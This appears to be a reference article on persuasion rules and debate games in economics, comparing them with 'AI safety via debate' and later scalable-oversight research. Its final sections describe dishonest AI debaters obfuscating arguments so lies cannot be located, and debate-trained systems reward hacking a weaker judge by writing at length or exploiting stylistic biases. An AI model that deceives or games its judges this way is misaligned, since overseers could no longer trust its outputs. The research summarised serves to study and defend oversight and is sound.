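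Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, showed that neither commitment nor randomisation has any value if the listener's utility is a concave transformation of the speaker's. Roughly, this condition means that the listener never prefers a gamble between extreme actions to a middle action that the speaker likes equally well. With only two actions there is no middle one, so the condition always holds. In state 1 of the counterexample, the listener's payoffs from the three actions, ordered from worst to best for the speaker, are 0, −1 and 1, and the dip in the middle violates concavity.

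Hart, Kremer and Perry, in *Evidence Games*, reached a similar conclusion for a listener who sets a reward. The speaker has verifiable evidence, chooses which pieces to disclose, and wants the highest reward he can get. The outcome is the same whether the listener commits to a reward policy in advance or chooses the reward after seeing the evidence. This result requires that the speaker can disclose all his evidence, and that the listener's expected payoff falls as the reward moves away from a single best level. Hart, Kremer and Perry also assume that a speaker reveals everything when he would do equally well by withholding some evidence. This assumption helps to exclude the kind of bad equilibria that credibility alone allows.

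Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) proved in *Mechanisms with Evidence* that commitment is unnecessary in a broad class of problems with several informed parties. In one of their examples, a dean has one job slot to give to a department. Each department wants the slot and may have evidence of how much the dean would gain by awarding it there. A department that is better than others presenting the same evidence would like to stand out, but lacks the evidence to do so. A worse department may be hiding evidence. Promising it a better chance of the slot in return for the truth would defeat the dean's purpose, because he wants the truth in order to give it a smaller chance.

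The theorem requires each party's private information to be independent of the others', and each party to be able to present all its evidence. It also requires that what a party knows can reverse its preferences over the outcomes but not otherwise change them.

The five-aspect debate meets Ben-Porath and colleagues' condition on preferences, because there are two outcomes and each debater wants the same one in every state. It fails their other two conditions, because both debaters know the same state and each can present only one aspect. The debate also satisfies Sher's concavity condition, but his theorem and the 2006 theorem each concern a single speaker. None of these theorems therefore covers the sequential debate, and the credibility of its optimal rule rests on the case-by-case check in the 2001 paper.

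The debate also differs from the optimal mechanism of Ben-Porath and colleagues, who prove that each party's best report in their mechanism does not depend on what the others say. It therefore makes no difference there whether the parties speak together or in turn. In the five-aspect debate, the listener benefits from hearing debater 2 because debater 2's best reply depends on debater 1's argument.

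A listener who commits to a rule by announcing it may also teach people how to lie. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, begin with a man who wanted to enter a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess told him he could get in only if he was meeting a friend inside, so he said he was. He later explained that he would not have known which lie to tell if she had not told him the rule. In their model, the listener must publish his conditions, and the speaker uses any condition he violates as a guide to changing his story. The listener tries to word the conditions so that they lead only deserving speakers to an acceptable answer.

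### Laboratory tests

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested games based on the 2004 and 2006 models with 540 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a speaker saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told the listener what they were, truthfully or not. A good hand had to total at least 11 in some sessions and at least 9 in others. The speaker earned a point if the listener accepted the hand, and the listener earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

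In one version of the experiment, the listener saw neither card. In another he chose one to check, and in a third the speaker chose one to show him. The listener could not commit to a rule in any version. In his best equilibrium with evidence, he accepts hands with a card of at least 7 when the required total is 11, or at least 6 when it is 9. The table compares the share of correct decisions in the experiment with the share in the listener's best equilibrium.

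| Required total | Result | No card seen | Listener checks one | Speaker shows one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | Observed | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| 11 | Best equilibrium | 56% | 81% | 81% |
| 9 | Observed | 64% | 87% | 83% |
| 9 | Best equilibrium | 66% | 89% | 89% |

Listeners did much better with evidence, and it made no significant difference whether they or the speaker chose the card. When listeners chose, their results were not significantly below the best equilibrium. When the speaker chose, they fell significantly short of it, but only by four to six percentage points. This is encouraging for the theory because the games also have worse equilibria. In one, where the speaker chooses the card and the required total is 11, the listener rejects every hand, whatever card the speaker shows.

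However, the players did not follow the best equilibrium closely. With a required total of 11, speakers who claimed a good hand showed their higher card 96% of the time, as one would expect. But when listeners chose which card to check, they picked the higher of two unequal claims only 65% of the time, apparently to catch liars by surprise. Listeners found a false claim in 30% of the hands that speakers reported as good, and nearly always rejected those hands. Speakers reported most bad hands as good in every version. Burdea and colleagues calculate that one of Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rules would have been close to the best response to what speakers did.

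In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues also confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions in an experiment where a speaker selects evidence from a larger pool. Both experiments had only one speaker, so they do not show whether a listener facing two debaters would arrive at the rule with three mistakes or the convention with seven.

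## Comparison with AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check unaided. It suggests training two AI systems to argue with each other before a human judge, who plays the part of the listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. Each system chooses an answer to a question and defends it, and both may choose the same answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

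The main theoretical result concerns which questions a judge with limited time can settle. On his own, he can settle only those that take a reasonable number of steps to answer. If one system shows him a solution, he can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check. If two systems debate as well as possible, he can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. (Complexity theorists call this class PSPACE, and "reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) The debaters narrow a long dispute to a single step, and the judge checks that step. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no errors within his limits.

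*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this proposal mathematically. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) presents a more abstract model as a contribution to the same line of work. None of these three papers cites Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 paper, so the comparisons below between AI debate and the five-aspect model, and the calculations that apply the later models to five aspects, are original to this reference.

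### How the judge reads the evidence

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the four revealed pixels. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The honest program won for 85.2% of the pictures, whereas the judge could identify only 48.2% of them from four random pixels. When the other program did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest program won only 59.7% of the time.

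Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen non-black pixels and kept it fixed during the debates. The judge therefore treated each pixel as if it had been chosen at random, even though a debater had chosen it to win. Its accuracy rose anyway, presumably because the honest debater could pick the pixels that best distinguished its digit from the liar's. In the five-aspect problem, no aspect is more informative than another, so an honest debater has no such advantage.

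Kovařík and Carey describe a similar judge in what they call feature debate. The world is a list of features, and the question is about some function of them. The debaters take turns revealing the true values of features, and each makes the same number of arguments. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because the judge can check one feature, so a debater would lose if he told a lie that his opponent could expose. After the last argument, the judge updates his beliefs correctly on the values he has seen but ignores that the debaters selected them.

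Suppose such a judge hears one argument from each side in the five-aspect problem. In the 30 states where the score is one all, he can only guess, because the three remaining aspects are as likely to favour one debater as the other. He makes 15 mistakes on average, compared with three under the optimal sequential rule, which uses the same number of arguments. Even if each debater could make two arguments, he would average ten mistakes, because he would see a tie in all 20 states where the aspects split three to two.

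Kovařík and Carey prove that feature debate reaches the truth if each debater has time to reveal every relevant feature. With one fewer argument, the result can be as wrong as possible. Their example is the question of whether every feature on a list has the value 1. If they all do, the honest debater must reveal the whole list, while his opponent only has to avoid helping him. A listener who drew conclusions from omissions could settle this question with one argument. He would ask the opponent to show a listed feature with the value 0 and, if the opponent could not, conclude that there was none.

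Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of speaking to detect a bad debate without knowing the truth. If this makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from reliable. The test would not reveal their judge's 15 mistakes in the five-aspect problem, because he sees the same ties whoever speaks first.

"AI safety via debate" uses the debaters' choices in one special case, where the arguments are independent pieces of evidence and each debater presents his strongest first. Each debater's remaining arguments are then no stronger than the last one he gave, so the judge can stop listening once the losing side cannot catch up. This inference saves the judge time, but in the 2001 model similar reasoning changes the verdict.

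The 2018 paper comes closer to the 2001 reasoning when it describes human judges. In one informal game, two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. If one of them lies about the colour of a pixel, the other can win by revealing it. Irving and colleagues conclude that a debater who does not use his pixel to refute a claim admits that the claim is true.

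"AI Safety via Debate" also predicts that a debater who changes the subject will lose. Suppose one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other answers with Bali. If the first then switches to Hawaii, he should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, an audience interprets a reply to Bangkok that cites a distant city in much the same way.

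### What the debaters may say

Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the listener could avoid all mistakes if debaters could do more than present proven arguments in their own favour, and they give two ways to allow this.

In the first, debater 1 claims, without proof, that three aspects favour him. Debater 2 wins only if he proves that one of the three favours him instead. If debater 1 has a majority, he can name three aspects that do favour him, and debater 2 cannot disprove any of them. If at most two aspects favour debater 1, any three he names must include at least one that favours debater 2. The debater with the majority therefore wins in all 32 states, and the listener never has to check more than one proof. The same method would work with 99 aspects, where debater 1 would have to name 50.

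AI debate relies on the same principle. The judge accepts a claim because an informed opponent with every reason to refute it has not done so. For example, to settle how many prime numbers lie below a very large number, Irving and colleagues would have one debater state the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too, and the other debater says which. They repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge checks.

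For questions that depend on many pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest a protocol even closer to the three-aspect one. One debater summarises the evidence, and the other may challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, as in the five-aspect problem, but are unsure about more complicated cases. The three mistakes that remain in the 2001 model thus come from both its ban on unproven claims and the listener's lack of time.

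The second protocol still bans unproven claims but allows debater 1 to concede an aspect by showing that it favours his opponent. Suppose the aspects are arranged in a circle. If debater 1 argues that an aspect favours him, debater 2 must answer with one of the next two aspects. If debater 1 concedes an aspect, debater 2 must answer with the aspect just before it or one of the two just after it. Debater 2 loses if he has no such answer.

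For example, suppose aspects 1, 2 and 4 favour debater 1. He cannot win by arguing for any of them, because debater 2 can answer with aspect 3 or 5. But if he concedes aspect 5, debater 2 can only answer with aspect 1, 2 or 4, all of which favour debater 1.

Each opening wins for debater 1 only if he holds a particular set of three aspects, so he can never win without a majority. Without concessions he has only five openings, too few for the ten possible sets of three. Concessions give him five more, so each set has its own opening. If he holds four or five aspects, some three of them are next to one another, and he can win by arguing for the first of those three.

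The programs in the digit experiment were similarly restricted, since they could reveal only non-black pixels. Most successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think the restriction probably caused this, because without it an honest program could have ruled out an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

### Why an irrelevant criterion helps

Heckett and Conitzer imagine a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage were more often followed by higher or lower productivity. Two economists know every case, but they want opposite policies. The politician has time to check four examples from each. Both can easily find four that support their side, so he learns nothing by counting them.

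In the model, the listener publicly commits to a rule that gives each debater's chance of winning for every pair of moves. The debaters then move at the same time, and the facts determine which moves each has available. In the main version, each debater also knows the other's available moves. A sequential debate can be rewritten as a simultaneous one, but the listener can no longer freely set the chances of winning for every pair of moves. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their error bounds would hold under this constraint.

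They prove that it is NP-complete to determine whether a perfect rule exists, meaning one that never gives the wrong debater any chance of winning. A computer can quickly check a proposed rule, but no known method can quickly determine in every case whether a perfect one exists. The proof takes a standard hard problem, choosing true or false for each of several variables to satisfy a list of conditions, and translates it into a problem about debate rules. A perfect rule would have to pick a winning value for each variable, and those values would satisfy all the conditions. This result concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so it does not imply that a problem with five aspects is difficult.

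If one side has many more moves than the other, however, a rule chosen largely at random can do very well. The listener marks a small random fraction of each debater's moves as favoured. A favoured move beats an unfavoured one, and two unfavoured moves give each debater an even chance of winning. For every pair of favoured moves, the listener tosses a coin to decide which wins. He announces the favoured moves, the rule and the results of the coin tosses before the debate.

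In the politician's case, suppose that 32 examples support one economist and 8 support the other. A move consists of four examples, so the first economist has 35,960 possible moves and the second has only 70. The listener favours each move with a probability of about 0.0045. On average, the first economist, who should win, has about 162 favoured moves, while the second has about 0.3 and usually has none. Even if the second has one or two, the first almost certainly has one that beats them. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that some rule of this kind has an error probability below 0.000035.

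They give a more natural illustration of the same idea. The politician could announce that he will be more impressed by countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but an economist with more examples is more likely to have some that qualify, so the arbitrary demand tests how much evidence a debater has to choose from. If one country in eight qualified at random, an economist with 32 examples would have at least one that qualified about 99% of the time, compared with about 66% for an economist with eight.

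The requirement that a reply be near the first argument works the same way. Suppose debater 1 has presented aspect 1. If debater 2 may answer with any aspect, he can answer whether two or three of the other four favour him. If he must answer with aspect 2, he succeeds with probability 3/4 in the states where three favour him, but only 1/2 in those where two do. Nearness matters here only because it fixes the aspect before debater 2 chooses his reply.

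These probabilities also suggest why a split of three to two is difficult. In the politician's case, one side has four times as many facts, and because each move combines four facts, it has over 500 times as many moves. In the five-aspect problem, each argument concerns one aspect, so the ratio of arguments remains 3 to 2. Heckett and Conitzer also construct a problem in which one side has three possible moves and the other two, and no rule has an error probability below 1/6. But the two sides can share moves in that problem, so the bound does not apply directly to the five aspects.

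The listener is more likely to err if the debaters cannot see each other's options. For this case, Heckett and Conitzer suggest putting all the possible moves of both debaters in one random order and ruling for whoever makes the higher-ranked move. Each debater only needs to play his highest-ranked move, so he does not need to know the other's options. On average, the wrong debater wins with a probability equal to his share of the available moves. For the two economists, this probability is 70 out of 36,030, or about 0.2%, which is over 50 times the bound when they know each other's options. In a three-to-two split with one aspect per argument, it is 40%, and over all 32 states the rule makes ten mistakes on average.

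An example based on rock-paper-scissors shows why knowing the other side's options matters. If the debater who should lose has only rock and the one who should win has only paper, the usual rules of the game give the right result, as they do for the other two pairs. But if the debater who should win has all three moves and does not know which one his opponent has, no rule can reduce the error probability below 1/6, so having more options makes the right result less certain. In a sequential debate, he would hear his opponent's move first and could choose the one that beats it.

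### Debaters who cannot find the false claim

The three-aspect protocol works because debater 2 knows which of debater 1's claims is false. When the debaters are AI systems, both may lack this knowledge. A dishonest system can break an easy question into many difficult claims, so that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but cannot find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

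*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win without much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The debaters may misreport what a person would think of a step, so the judge consults real people about a small, fixed number of steps. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) assumed that evidence is truthful, whereas these protocols rely on occasional checks. But the honest debater must be able to write out an argument that people could, with enough time, check from beginning to end.

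In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to remove that requirement. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover must then identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither system can find the flaw in an argument, the estimator wins. An honest estimator can therefore defeat a dishonest prover on average with a comparable amount of computation. However, an honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion.

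In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain this condition with a majority vote. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and one debater cites two-thirds of them as support. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers he cites do not support it, so his opponent has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing him by checking one at random. But if he cites 50 papers out of 99, a single false citation is enough to overturn the majority, and his opponent may have to check all 50. Under their protocol, the opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive in this way.

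This difficulty differs from that of a close split in the 2001 model, where both debaters know every fact but may not be able to prove enough of them to the listener. Here, a debater could prove that a citation was false if he knew which one it was. A bare majority of three out of five would be easier to handle, because checking one of the three claims at random would expose a lie at least a third of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if it can use only people's judgements and no information about how they reach them.

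Equal knowledge also does not make two AI systems equally persuasive. Irving and colleagues proposed using copies of the same system, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. But even copies can differ in how well they argue their assigned sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that a system argues better for what it believes. This helps the judge only when the belief is correct. The difference could not arise in the 2001 model, which does not represent how well a debater presents an argument.

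The experiments most like the 2001 model let debaters quote from a text that the judge cannot see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) cites earlier work of this kind in which non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Quotations give the judge missing information, but they may not make up for a lack of ability. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an earlier study of weaker AI judges on tasks including mathematics and coding found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which a single AI system argues its case to the judge.

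In the 2001 model, the listener also follows a rule that the debaters know. But AI systems in training learn what persuades the judge, which may not be what the designers intended. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker AI model judged a stronger one, and the system that criticised answers soon dominated by writing at length because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers think that debate training will lead systems to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separates this problem from the choice of evidence by varying the style of each argument while keeping its facts, conclusions and stated certainty fixed. A listener following any of the persuasion rules in the 2001 model would give the same verdict regardless of style.
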